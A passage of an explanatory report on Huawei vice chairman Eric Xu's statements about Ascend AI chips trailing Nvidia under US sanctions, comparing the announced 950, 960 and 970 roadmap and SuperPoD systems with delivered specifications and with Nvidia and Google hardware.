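# Eric Xu on China's chip gap and Huawei's 2025 Ascend roadmap

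## What Eric Xu has said about the gap with Nvidia

Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun) is vice chairman of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and computer chips. He is also one of its rotating chairmen, who take six-month turns leading the board. On 18 September 2025, at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai, he published a three-year plan for the company's Ascend AI chips, which Huawei calls neural processing units (NPUs). They compete with the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, which do most of the world's AI computing. The same day, Chinese media reported Xu as saying that American sanctions had left each Huawei chip weaker than one of Nvidia's.

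### The sanctions

Huawei designs its chips and relies on other companies to manufacture them. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a name such as 7 nm or 5 nm. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and generally uses less energy per operation. A designer limited to an older node can still add transistors by using a larger die (the single piece of silicon) or by putting several dies in one package (the finished device). Both options add expense and use more electricity. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the logic die and supplies data fast enough to keep the die from sitting idle.

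The United States restricted all of these in stages. Lim (2025), in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*, dates the start to 2019, when Washington barred Huawei from acquiring advanced components. It did so through the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. In 2020 new rules stopped Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading contract manufacturer, from making Huawei's chips. Mainland manufacturers could not take over the work at the same level because they cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which the Dutch company ASML makes, according to the AI-generated digest beside Caixin's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025). In December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to HBM. Huawei published its roadmap nine months later. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists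 TSMC's leading processes and the newest memory from global suppliers among the things Huawei had to do without.

### From the Ascend 910 to the 2024 keynote

Xu's early comparisons favored Huawei. He announced Huawei's AI strategy and its first AI chip at the 2018 conference, and when the larger Ascend 910 went on sale in August 2019, he said that no other AI processor had more computing power. Yicai Global credited the 910 with "the greatest computing density", and Caixin's digest also put it ahead of the mainstream Nvidia GPUs of the time. Neither report cites a test of the chip itself. The only measurement Yicai Global reported was for the Atlas 900, a cluster of thousands of 910s, which trained the image-recognition network ResNet-50 in 59.8 seconds, compared with a previous record of 69.8 seconds.

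The lead did not last, because Huawei soon had no way to replace the chips it sold. Xu told reporters in 2025 that Huawei had had so few 910s that "we didn't dare sell them to internet customers". Huawei kept them for key national industries and public services, according to TMTPost's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair* (2025). That choice probably did damage beyond the lost sales, since China's internet companies were among the likeliest to train large models, and their engineers kept working with Nvidia's tools. According to an undated note by the chip analysts TechInsights, Huawei could no longer supply systems with the accelerator, though customers could still rent it through Huawei's cloud service, and the sanctions had also blocked a move to 5 nm. TechInsights concluded that Huawei's AI ambitions were impossible until it resolved the sanctions. This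 was too pessimistic, since Huawei later brought out the 910B and 910C with the sanctions unresolved.

Xu's better-known remarks from the next few years were about the industry as a whole, not how Ascend chips compared with GPUs. In 2021, at Huawei's analyst summit, he warned that "unwarranted U.S. sanctions" could set off a global economic crisis. In March 2023 he predicted that China's semiconductor industry would rescue itself and become strong and self-reliant.

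He came closer in his keynote of September 2024, which made five points. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the official English transcript of the following year's keynote, restates them:

1. AI cannot keep advancing without a sustainable supply of computing power.
2. Chip factories on the Chinese mainland will trail the leading process nodes "for a relatively long time".
3. Only the nodes that are available in practice can provide that supply.
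4. AI has become the main source of demand for computing, and this is changing how computing systems are built.
5. Huawei's strategy is a new architecture, with SuperPoDs (many chips on one fast network, meant to work as a single computer) and SuperClusters (several SuperPoDs joined together).

The second point implies most of what Xu later admitted. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so if mainland factories trail TSMC for a long time, Huawei's chips will tend to trail Nvidia's for about as long, unless better design makes up the difference. Xu did not draw that conclusion in the five points, and he did not quantify the lag.

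### What he said in September 2025

A year later, Xu said that sanctions kept Huawei from manufacturing at TSMC, and so "the computing power of a single Huawei chip still lags behind Nvidia's", according to a China Daily (2025) report published on the day of the speech. The next day, China Business News' *Building the world's strongest computing power, Huawei's Xu Zhijun discusses chip progress* (2025) carried a rougher translation of the same sentence, in which Huawei is "unable to invest in TSMC chips". This looks like a literal rendering of the Chinese term for sending a design to the factory. Both reports immediately follow this concession with Xu's claim that Huawei, having spent more than thirty years connecting people and machines, can join chips by the ten thousand and still have the most powerful computing in the world.

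It is not certain where Xu said this. China Business News places the sentence at the end of his speech, but Huawei's official English transcript contains neither the sentence nor any mention of TSMC. The closest passage is about the origins of UnifiedBus, Huawei's protocol for connecting chips, where Xu says that "for reasons we all know" the company lacks access to advanced process nodes. TMTPost also reports that he ended the keynote on UnifiedBus rather than chips, and quotes his closing lines. He may have added the sentence on stage and Huawei may have left it out of the published text, or reporters may have taken it from a group interview that Caixin confirms he gave the same day. China Daily's account is slight evidence for the speech, because in it Xu follows the sentence by "reaffirming" his wish to work with the industry, much as he does at the end of the transcript. Only the venue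 is in doubt, since he said much the same in the interview.

There he was more specific, and also more flattering to his own product. By TMTPost's account, which is an admiring one, he made three concessions:

- **Computing power and electricity.** A single chip's computing power was "slightly lower" than Nvidia's and its power consumption "a bit higher". Apart from that, he said, Huawei had the advantage across the board.
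- **Generations.** HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, had once been a generation ahead of others and was now "one or two generations behind". He added that nobody knew how many it would be in future. He did not say what he was counting as a generation, or name Nvidia as the company ahead.
- **Software.** Huawei's ecosystem and toolchain "still lag behind Nvidia's". He put this down mainly to habit, because engineers who know Nvidia's tools are reluctant to switch. He also ruled out making Ascend compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, on the ground that Nvidia could one day close it off.

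"Slightly lower" does not fit the figures Xu had shown that morning. He advertised the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a machine planned for late 2026, by comparing it with Nvidia's planned NVL144 system. Huawei's would have 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times the computing power. He left out the comparison per processor, but these figures imply that each Nvidia processor would have about eight and a half times the computing power of an Ascend. Even that understates Nvidia's lead, because the "144" in the system's name counts dies, and Nvidia puts two of them in each package.

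"Slightly" better describes the gap between two older chips, Huawei's Ascend 910C and Nvidia's H100. Xu said the 384-chip SuperPoD that Huawei was then selling had a peak of 300 PFLOPS, or about 0.78 PFLOPS for each 910C. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second. The H100, which went on sale in 2022, manages just under 1 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so the 910C was a little behind it. The 910C was much further behind what Nvidia was selling by 2025, and further still behind what Nvidia had announced for 2026.

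### Whether he had changed his mind

Xu had not changed his view of what caused the gap. He opened the 2025 keynote by repeating his five points from 2024, and the remark about TSMC follows from the second.

Xu's remarks were new in two ways. First, he named Nvidia and said Huawei was behind it, chip for chip. This was new only from Xu. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had already told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that a single Huawei chip was a generation behind American ones, and that Huawei used mathematics to make up for physics and clusters to make up for single chips. Lim, reporting on that interview, stresses Ren's confidence that open-source design and chip packaging would let China withstand the controls. Xu repeated Ren's line in September when he spoke of using "math to compensate for physics".

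The other novelty, and the bigger departure, was the roadmap. China Business News reported in its headline that Xu was discussing chip progress "again after six years". A year later, *对话徐直军*, an article in TMTPost's Chinese edition (钛媒体), recalled that people in 2025 had wanted to know whether Huawei could make AI chips at all and when it could deliver them. Xu answered with names, release quarters and specifications for chips up to the end of 2028. The two novelties are probably connected. Once a company publishes the performance of its next three generations of chips, anyone can compare the figures with Nvidia's, so the company gains little by keeping quiet about the difference.

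If Xu changed his mind about anything, it was about how long the trouble would last, and he did so before the 2025 admission. TMTPost describes Huawei in 2019 as cautiously optimistic, releasing the 910 on schedule in the belief that the impact of the sanctions would pass. By 2024, Xu was telling customers to plan for a long lag. The 2025 admission was one result of that reversal.

### His remarks in 2026

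In spring 2026, Xu briefly seemed to play down the lag. Gong (2026), in *Huawei's 'Tau Scaling Law' promises high-end chip performance on mature nodes*, reports an interview in which he said that manufacturers could reach cutting-edge performance with 7 nm-class technology if they followed "He's Law", a Huawei design method, and that this would cost less than moving to the latest nodes. "Why wouldn't they?" he asked. If this held in full, the lag in nodes would hardly matter, and the second point from 2024 would be much weaker. The chip analyst Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, saw "little new" in Huawei's scaling laws.

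By autumn 2026, Xu had returned to his earlier position. He and Liao Heng, HiSilicon's chief scientist, took questions from the press at Huawei's 2026 conference on 17 September, according to 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). Xu said there was nothing wrong with the design of Huawei's individual chips, but domestic manufacturing technology still held them back. He said he had made this point many times, according to the record of the session in 中国经济网's *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (2026). He also claimed that Huawei led the world in connecting chips into one computer.

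He conceded the gap twice more in the same session, each time in passing. 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026) reports that he said customers abroad will consider Ascend for the sake of a secure supply, although it still trails its competitors. Asked about self-sufficiency, just after claiming that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, he allowed that Chinese chips might be somewhat less advanced. He argued that it mattered more to have chips at all, and not to depend on a seller who might agree one day and refuse the next. This added a second argument to the one he had made the year before, that a stronger system could make up for a weaker chip.

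Liao, by contrast, said Ascend's first obstacle had been software more than hardware. Researchers had grown up with CUDA, he said, which two years earlier had given Nvidia an overwhelming advantage. Since then models had become harder to program efficiently with the old tools, leading laboratories had moved to new programming languages and compilers, and CUDA had become less important. He thought the overall gap with Nvidia had narrowed a great deal. This is encouraging for the third of Xu's 2025 concessions but does little about the first two, because better compilers do not put more transistors on a die. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI published a week after the conference, found Huawei still behind on performance per chip. They expect it to improve substantially by 2030, but think that export controls affect its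 most important means of improving and that it is unlikely to catch up. They largely agree with Xu, at least about the cause of the gap.

Xu's account of why Huawei worked on connecting chips changed between the two interviews. In 2025 he presented the work as something the sanctions had forced on Huawei, saying "Innovation is sometimes forced". In 2026 he insisted that the research had begun before the sanctions. The dates in 钛媒体 partly support this later account. Huawei's teams had worked on several kinds of chip and memory connection before 2019, and the company made interconnection a strategic direction that year. But the UnifiedBus project formally began in July 2020, more than a year after the US listing and two months after Washington announced the rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC.

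## The Ascend 950, 960 and 970: promised and delivered

In September 2025 Xu announced four chips in three generations. He said Huawei would release one generation a year, each with double the computing power of the one before. The table shows the plan as he presented it. The memory figures for the 960 and 970 come from Tom's Hardware, and those for the 950PR come from Epoch AI, the research group for which Somala and Bye compared Huawei with Nvidia.

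| Chip | Due | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 | Q4 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | about 2.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 4 | 8 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |

FP8 and FP4 are 8-bit and 4-bit number formats. A chip can do more operations per second with shorter numbers, but less precisely. The interconnect column shows how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, counting both directions. Xu did not give this speed for the 960 and said only that it would have twice as many ports as the 950. Epoch AI calculated the 960's 2.2 TB/s from the total he gave for a SuperPoD.

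### One die, two chips

The 950PR and the 950DT share a logic die, but Huawei packages it with different memory, HiBL 1.0 in the PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the DT. The letters stand for each chip's intended work, with PR for prefill and recommendation and DT for decode and training.

A language model runs in two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model can process all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt together. The chip uses each model weight it fetches from memory for many tokens, so the speed of its arithmetic is the limit. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the weights again, along with the KV cache, which holds intermediate results from the text so far, so memory bandwidth is the limit.

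Suppose a model's weights take up 100 GB. A 950PR, reading 1.6 TB a second, needs 62.5 milliseconds to read them once, so it can take at most 16 decoding steps a second. A 950DT needs 25 milliseconds and can take up to 40 steps a second, although its arithmetic is no faster. Operators usually serve many users in each step, which increases both chips' token output, but the DT keeps its advantage as long as memory is the bottleneck. Training also needs high memory bandwidth, as well as fast links between chips.

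Xu presented the split as a way to save customers money, since they wouldn't have to pay for fast memory where it does little good. Epoch AI adds another reason, the limited supply of HBM. At the start of 2026, China's largest memory manufacturer, CXMT, made very little HBM but a good deal of LPDDR, the cheaper, low-power memory common in phones and laptops. Huawei could use plentiful, slower memory in the PR and keep scarce HBM for the DT. The two explanations are compatible, but only Epoch AI's also explains why the DT comes three quarters after the PR.

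If Epoch AI is right, HiBL 1.0 is not HBM in the usual sense, although Xu called it a low-cost HBM. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows two compute dies in the center and memory modules above and below, too far from the dies for the thousands of short wires that HBM needs. The memory's low bandwidth is also consistent with LPDDR. The evidence is circumstantial, and Epoch AI does not rule out that CXMT designed a custom or hybrid memory for Huawei.

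The 950PR's memory is slow, whatever type it is. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on speeding up part of a language model's calculations on Ascend chips, gives the two-die version of the 910 a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s per die, or 3.2 TB/s in total. The 950PR has half that total and the same 128 GB of capacity. Near the end of his roadmap, Xu said that all the new chips would have more memory than their predecessors and twice the bandwidth. By his own figures, that was wrong for both 950s, as even the DT has only a quarter more bandwidth than the 910C.

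### Where the doublings can come from

The gains from denser transistors, larger dies and more dies per package multiply together. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will gain very little from density. It expects SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to make both the 950 and the 960 on its N+3 process. The 970 will probably move to N+4, which should be about 20% denser. Under Xu's plan, computing power would still rise fourfold from the 950 to the 970.

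Dividing 4 by 1.2 leaves a factor of about 3.3 that must come from elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that the 950's two compute dies are roughly 400 mm² each. If all the remaining gain came from extra silicon, the 970 would need about 2,700 mm². Lithography machines cannot print a die much larger than 850 mm², so the 970 would need more than three dies of the maximum size, compared with two dies in Nvidia's current Blackwell chips. Faster clocks or more efficient circuits would reduce the area needed. Even so, Epoch AI's description of the plan as "largely a packaging roadmap rather than a process-node roadmap" seems fair.

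Larger dies reduce yield, the share of dies that work. Defects are scattered fairly evenly over a silicon wafer, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. Yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for one of Huawei's phone chips, which has an area of 137 mm². With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The formula gives about 35% for a 400 mm² die, so a factory that switched from 400 to 800 mm² would get roughly a third as much working silicon from each wafer. These figures are illustrations, not SMIC's real yields, and manufacturers can still use some faulty dies by switching off the damaged cores.

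Huawei seems to take the problem seriously. It made the 950 smaller than the 910C, which has two dies of about 665 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason, because many 910C dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

Huawei could instead keep the dies small and use more of them, but that shifts the risk to packaging. Each added die or memory stack is another part that can fail during assembly, and one failure can waste all the good parts around it. If each part had a 99% chance of being installed correctly, 94% of packages with six parts would work, compared with 89% of packages with twelve. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, but its silicon is about twice as dense. The TSMC process for its next chip, Rubin, fits 224 million transistors per mm², compared with 113 million for SMIC's N+3.

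Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks one logic die on another to fit more transistors into the same footprint. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and reports a 54% gain in density for the first of them. The first Ascend to use it should be the 990, in 2030. Large AI dies are much harder to stack, because they produce far more heat and both layers have to work. At the 12% yield in Epoch AI's illustration, both dies would work in only about one pair in a hundred. Nvidia's Feynman generation will reportedly stack logic in 2028, using a far denser process.

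### The gap per chip

Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, has a theoretical peak of 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4, 6.75 times the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. In FP8, Epoch AI compares the 950 with Nvidia's older H100, which has 1.98 PFLOPS to the 950's 1. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about half the FP8 performance of a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and Epoch AI infers a lag of four years.

The DT comes closer to the B300 on memory bandwidth, with 4 TB/s against 8 TB/s. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, though Huawei's price is a guess. At those prices, the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips tie on bandwidth per dollar. A buyer might reasonably care more about bandwidth per dollar for decoding. These are peak figures, however, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's more mature software to get more out of its hardware in practice.

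Epoch AI forecast that the FP4 gap would widen to about 17.5 times in 2027 and that Huawei would stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. The 17.5 figure appears to be Rubin's 35 PFLOPS divided by the 950's 2 PFLOPS. Under Xu's original schedule, the 950 would have been Huawei's best chip for most of 2027, because the 960 was not due until the last quarter.

### What had arrived by December 2026

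A company can call a chip ready once development is finished. The chip has launched when customers can order it, and is shipping in volume only when they receive it in large numbers. These events can be months apart, but press reports often treat them as one.

The 950PR launched on time, on 20 March 2026, in the Atlas 350, a card that fits into an ordinary server, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance* calls this the platform's commercial debut. According to Epoch AI, the chip was in mass production that same quarter, so Huawei also met its date by the stricter test of mass production.

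The Atlas 350 card fell short of the roadmap, with 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4 instead of 2, 112 GB of memory instead of 128, and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth instead of 1.6. Yield may again be the reason, since Huawei sells the 950 die with different numbers of working cores and the Atlas 350 uses one of the smaller counts. Huawei chose to compare the card with Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules, and claimed 2.8 times its performance.

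The 950DT took longer to appear, as planned. On 5 June Chen Lin, a Huawei vice president, said it would reach Huawei's cloud service later in the year, according to TechRadar's *Huawei just dropped a major AI chip surprise* (2026). SuperPoDs with Ascend 950 chips had entered commercial use by 17 September, according to TechNode's report from that day's conference, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Those chips could have been 950PRs rather than 950DTs, because Xu had said the PR would go into SuperPoD servers too.

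The clearest evidence of a 950DT in use dates from December. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports that the Chinese AI company MiniMax ran its M4 model on 950DTs at 1,589 tokens per second per chip. MiniMax said this matched rival models on Nvidia's GB300, which contains B300 chips. The comparison is between different models on different hardware, so it cannot show that the two chips are equally fast. M4 also moves its KV cache onto solid-state drives to get around the limits of HBM, which probably accounts for a good part of the result. Still, a customer was using the chip in the quarter Xu had named, though it is less clear whether Huawei was shipping it in volume.

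Huawei's specifications for two 950DT machines allow a closer check. According to Huawei's product pages, the Atlas 950 cabinet contains 64 of the chips and the Atlas 650E server contains eight. The last two columns below show each machine's totals divided by its number of chips.

| Per chip | Ascend 910C | 950DT as announced | 950DT in Atlas 950 | 950DT in Atlas 650E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 (PFLOPS) | none | 2 | 1.78 | 1.56 |
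| FP8 (PFLOPS) | none | 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 16-bit (PFLOPS) | 0.78 | not stated | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 96 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |

Memory falls furthest short of the announcement. Both machines have 96 GB per chip, a third less than Xu announced and a quarter less than the 910C has. Huawei also lists a 144 GB version. Epoch AI doubts that the 96 GB version is a chip with a faulty memory stack, because losing one of the four stacks would leave 108 GB and cut the bandwidth to 3 TB/s. It thinks that instead of twelve-layer stacks, Huawei used eight-layer ones, which CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce.

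At 16-bit precision, the 950 is weaker than the 910C, the chip it replaces. Its peak in the Atlas 950 is 38% below the 910C's, and its peak in the Atlas 650E is about 46% below. Huawei rates the fullest version of the die at about 0.55 PFLOPS, which is still 30% below the 910C. Most of the drop is due to the smaller dies, which reduced total logic area by about 40%. Huawei sells the 950DT as a training chip, but developers who train in a 16-bit format will get less compute from it than from a 910C.

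The 950 may also be slower than the 910C at 8 bits. The 910C has no FP8, but it can use INT8, an 8-bit whole-number format. Huawei's paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes this as comparable in efficiency to FP8 hardware. If the 910C runs INT8 at twice its 16-bit rate, as AI chips commonly do, it reaches about 1.5 PFLOPS. The 950's clear advantages are FP4, faster links between chips and, in the DT, higher memory bandwidth. Xu also promised it would be easier to program.

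The lower figures slightly widen the gap with Nvidia. The B300's FP4 performance is about 7.6 times the Atlas 950's 1.78 PFLOPS per chip and nearly 8.7 times the Atlas 650E's per-chip figure.

### The revision of September 2026

On 17 September 2026 David Wang (Wang Tao), another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced that the Ascend 960 would come out early and in two versions. He said development had gone better than expected. According to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026), the 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter ahead. Wang also added an Ascend 980 for 2029. The new specifications below come from *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (ServerNews, 2026).

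| Chip | Due | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 4.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

The 960DT is the chip Xu had announced, moved to an earlier date. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, pointed out that the 960PR has twice the FP4 speed Xu gave. Its FP8 speed did not improve. The 960PR therefore runs FP4 four times as fast as FP8, while the 960DT runs it twice as fast, so the two chips may not share a die as the 950s do. The 970 also shifted toward FP4, with its FP4 figure rising from 8 PFLOPS to 14 and its FP8 figure falling from 4 to 3.6.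 Huawei seems to be putting its effort into the shortest number format, which is useful mainly for running models that are already trained.

How early the 960s will be depends on what Wang meant by "ready" (就绪). Xu's 2025 dates were for chips becoming "available", but Wang may have meant only that the designs would be finished, in which case his "three quarters" compares two different milestones. Two press reports treated the milestones as the same. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) has both chips launching in the quarters Wang named, and Cooter's *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (2026) has the first one arriving nine months early. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) says only that the 960 would be commercially available in 2027. None of these dates commits Huawei to a production volume.

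Epoch AI published its forecast a week after Wang spoke but based it on the older roadmap. For instance, it expects the 960 generation in late 2027 and assumes 16 PFLOPS in FP4 for the 980, saying Huawei had given no specifications. The new figures cut the 17.5-fold gap for 2027 by at least half. Rubin's 35 PFLOPS would be 8.75 times the 960DT's 4 from early in the year, and about 4.4 times the 960PR's 8 from the third quarter. In 2028, Rubin Ultra would be 2.7 times as fast as the 970, based on Epoch AI's central estimate of 38 PFLOPS for Rubin Ultra and Huawei's 14 for the 970. If Rubin Ultra instead doubles Rubin's speed, at the top of Epoch AI's range, it would be 5 times as fast. Feynman, also due in 2028, should widen the gap again.

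Huawei's lag in years now depends heavily on the measure. Epoch AI had expected Huawei to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, with an 8-PFLOPS Ascend 970 in late 2028. The 960PR would reach the same FP4 speed in the third quarter of 2027, which cuts that lag from four years to less than three. In FP8, however, the 960PR and 960DT would only match the H100, about five years after it began shipping. The 960PR also has only about a ninth of Rubin's 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so its extra arithmetic speed will be of little use for decoding. The 960DT, with 9.6 TB/s, is much better suited to decoding but has only half the 960PR's FP4 speed.

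## SuperPoDs: joining thousands of weaker chips

Xu's remedy for weaker chips was to use far more of them. A language model's work consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and programmers can divide the multiplications among many chips that run at the same time. The chips then have to exchange partial results before they can go on. Roughly, the time for one step of a job is

time = W / (N × p) + c

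where W is the amount of arithmetic, N is the number of chips, p is the speed of each chip, and c is the time the chips spend waiting for each other's data. Sanctions keep p low. Huawei can compensate with a larger N, but a larger N usually means a larger c, so the plan depends on the network. In an interview after the 2025 keynote, Xu told TMTPost that foreign companies might build better individual chips but "still cannot build a supernode like Huawei's". (Supernode is another translation of SuperPoD.)

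### How a SuperPoD works

In a conventional AI cluster, each server holds about eight chips, which exchange data with each other much faster than with chips in other servers. A SuperPoD extends the fast network to hundreds or thousands of chips. Huawei's design for the Ascend 950 has three layers, according to Epoch AI:

1. A cabinet holds 64 chips, and neighboring chips have the shortest and fastest connections.
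2. Sixteen cabinets form a pod of 1,024 chips.
3. Another layer of switches joins eight pods, making 8,192 chips.

Most of the cabinets are too far apart for copper cables, which Xu said could connect two cabinets at most. He said existing optical cables had the range but were too unreliable. Huawei therefore redesigned the optical modules and built fault handling into every layer of the protocol. When a light path fails, the system should detect the fault and switch to another path on a scale of 100 nanoseconds, too quickly to disturb the running program. Xu claimed these changes made optical links 100 times more reliable and gave them a range of over 200 meters.

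UnifiedBus governs the traffic on these links. Processors, memory, solid-state drives and switches all use it and share one system of memory addresses, so a chip can reach data in another cabinet directly. Nvidia uses one protocol, NVLink, inside a rack and another, often InfiniBand, between racks. According to 芯智讯, HiSilicon's Liao Heng compared this to a journey by plane, train and car, where changing vehicles takes up much of the time. He said converting from NVLink to InfiniBand takes at least a microsecond, while a UnifiedBus packet can pass from the inner network to the outer one in perhaps 150 nanoseconds. Epoch AI warns against taking "unified" too literally, because Huawei still uses different links and switches at different distances, and its current systems keep separate networks for some kinds of traffic.

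### The promised machines

Huawei was already selling the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD when Xu announced two successors in September 2025. One EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS, and one PB is 1,000 TB. The memory and bandwidth totals for the Atlas 900 A3 are the per-chip figures multiplied by 384.

| SuperPoD | Due | Chips | Cabinets | Peak computing power | Memory | Total link bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
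| Atlas 900 A3 | on sale | 384 (910C) | 16 | 0.3 EFLOPS (16-bit) | 49 TB | 0.3 PB/s |
| Atlas 950 | Q4 2026 | 8,192 (950DT) | 160 | 8 EFLOPS (FP8), 16 (FP4) | 1,152 TB | 16.3 PB/s |
| Atlas 960 | Q4 2027 | 15,488 (960) | 220 | 30 EFLOPS (FP8), 60 (FP4) | 4,460 TB | 34 PB/s |

The Atlas 950 has 160 cabinets, 128 for chips and 32 for communications equipment. It needs 1,000 square meters of floor space, and the Atlas 960 needs 2,200.

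The Atlas 950 SuperCluster, also due in the fourth quarter of 2026, would combine 64 SuperPoDs, with more than 520,000 chips and 524 EFLOPS in FP8. Its successor, due a year later, would have more than a million chips and 2,000 EFLOPS. Customers can connect the SuperPoDs with RoCE, a common way of moving data between servers over Ethernet, or with a version of UnifiedBus that runs on Ethernet switches. Huawei recommends the UnifiedBus version, which it says needs fewer switches and optical modules.

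Xu promised that the Atlas 950 would have 17 times the training speed of the Atlas 900 A3. It has 21 times as many chips, so each chip would do about a fifth less training work than one in the 900 A3. The cause may be the network, the 950's weaker 16-bit arithmetic, or both. For inference (running a trained model), he promised a 26.5-fold gain, or about a quarter more per chip, with the help of FP4.

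Huawei has since specified a weaker version of the 950DT for the Atlas 950. With that version, 8,192 chips would have a total of 7.5 EFLOPS of FP8 compute and 786 TB of memory.

### Nvidia, xAI and Google

Xu mainly compared the Atlas 950 with Nvidia's NVL144. The Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times the processors, 6.7 times the computing power, 15 times the memory and 62 times the link bandwidth. By his figures, each Ascend has a little less than one eighth of the computing power of an Nvidia die, or one seventeenth of that of a two-die package. Nvidia itself began counting packages in 2026, when it renamed the system NVL72.

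The Atlas 950 also fills 160 cabinets, while the NVL144 is a single rack. Seven Nvidia racks would slightly exceed the computing power of the whole SuperPoD, although a slower network would connect them. The 62-fold bandwidth advantage also comes from the number of chips, since each Nvidia Rubin chip has 3.6 TB/s of link bandwidth, counting both directions, compared with 2 TB/s for an Ascend 950. A customer who could buy either machine would need a good reason to accept the extra space and equipment of the Atlas, but many of Huawei's customers do not have that choice.

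Nvidia's rack arrived roughly when Xu expected. ASUS (2026), which builds the systems, announced in November that it was ramping up shipments that quarter. Xu had also said that the Atlas 950 would beat the larger NVL576 "on all fronts". Nvidia then planned the NVL576 for 2027, but Epoch AI now lists it for 2028 and expects at least 35 PFLOPS in FP4 from each of its chips. If the 576 are packages, as Epoch AI's table implies, the system would have at least 20 EFLOPS, more than the Atlas 950's 16, though Huawei should have the Atlas 960 by then.

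Xu compared the Atlas 950 SuperCluster with Colossus, the computing cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, which he called the largest in the world. He said the SuperCluster would have 2.5 times as many processors and 1.3 times the computing power. Each Ascend would therefore have about half the power of an average Colossus processor. This gap is smaller than the one with the NVL144 because Xu was comparing Huawei's future chips with ones xAI had already installed. The SuperCluster was more than a year away, and it would lead only if neither xAI nor anyone else built something larger in the meantime.

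Xu's broadest claim was that the Atlas 950 would remain the world's most powerful SuperPoD for years, well ahead "across all major metrics". Huawei's press release (2025) also called its new SuperPoDs the most powerful in the world. But Google had announced a stronger machine five months earlier. By Google's own figures, a full pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips delivers 42.5 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision. That is more than five times the Atlas 950's computing power and exceeds the 30 EFLOPS Xu promised for the Atlas 960 at the end of 2027. With 192 GB per chip, the Ironwood pod has about 1,770 TB of memory, which is also more than the Atlas 950 has. Huawei leads in link bandwidth, with 2 TB/s per chip compared with the 1.2 TB/s Google lists.

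Xu's claim was already wrong on peak computing power when he made it. Google links cubes of 64 chips in a three-dimensional grid through optical switches, and Epoch AI notes that communication in such a grid depends heavily on where the chips sit. The same is true of Huawei's layered network, so this is not a good reason to treat the two machines as different in kind.

### How well the chips work together

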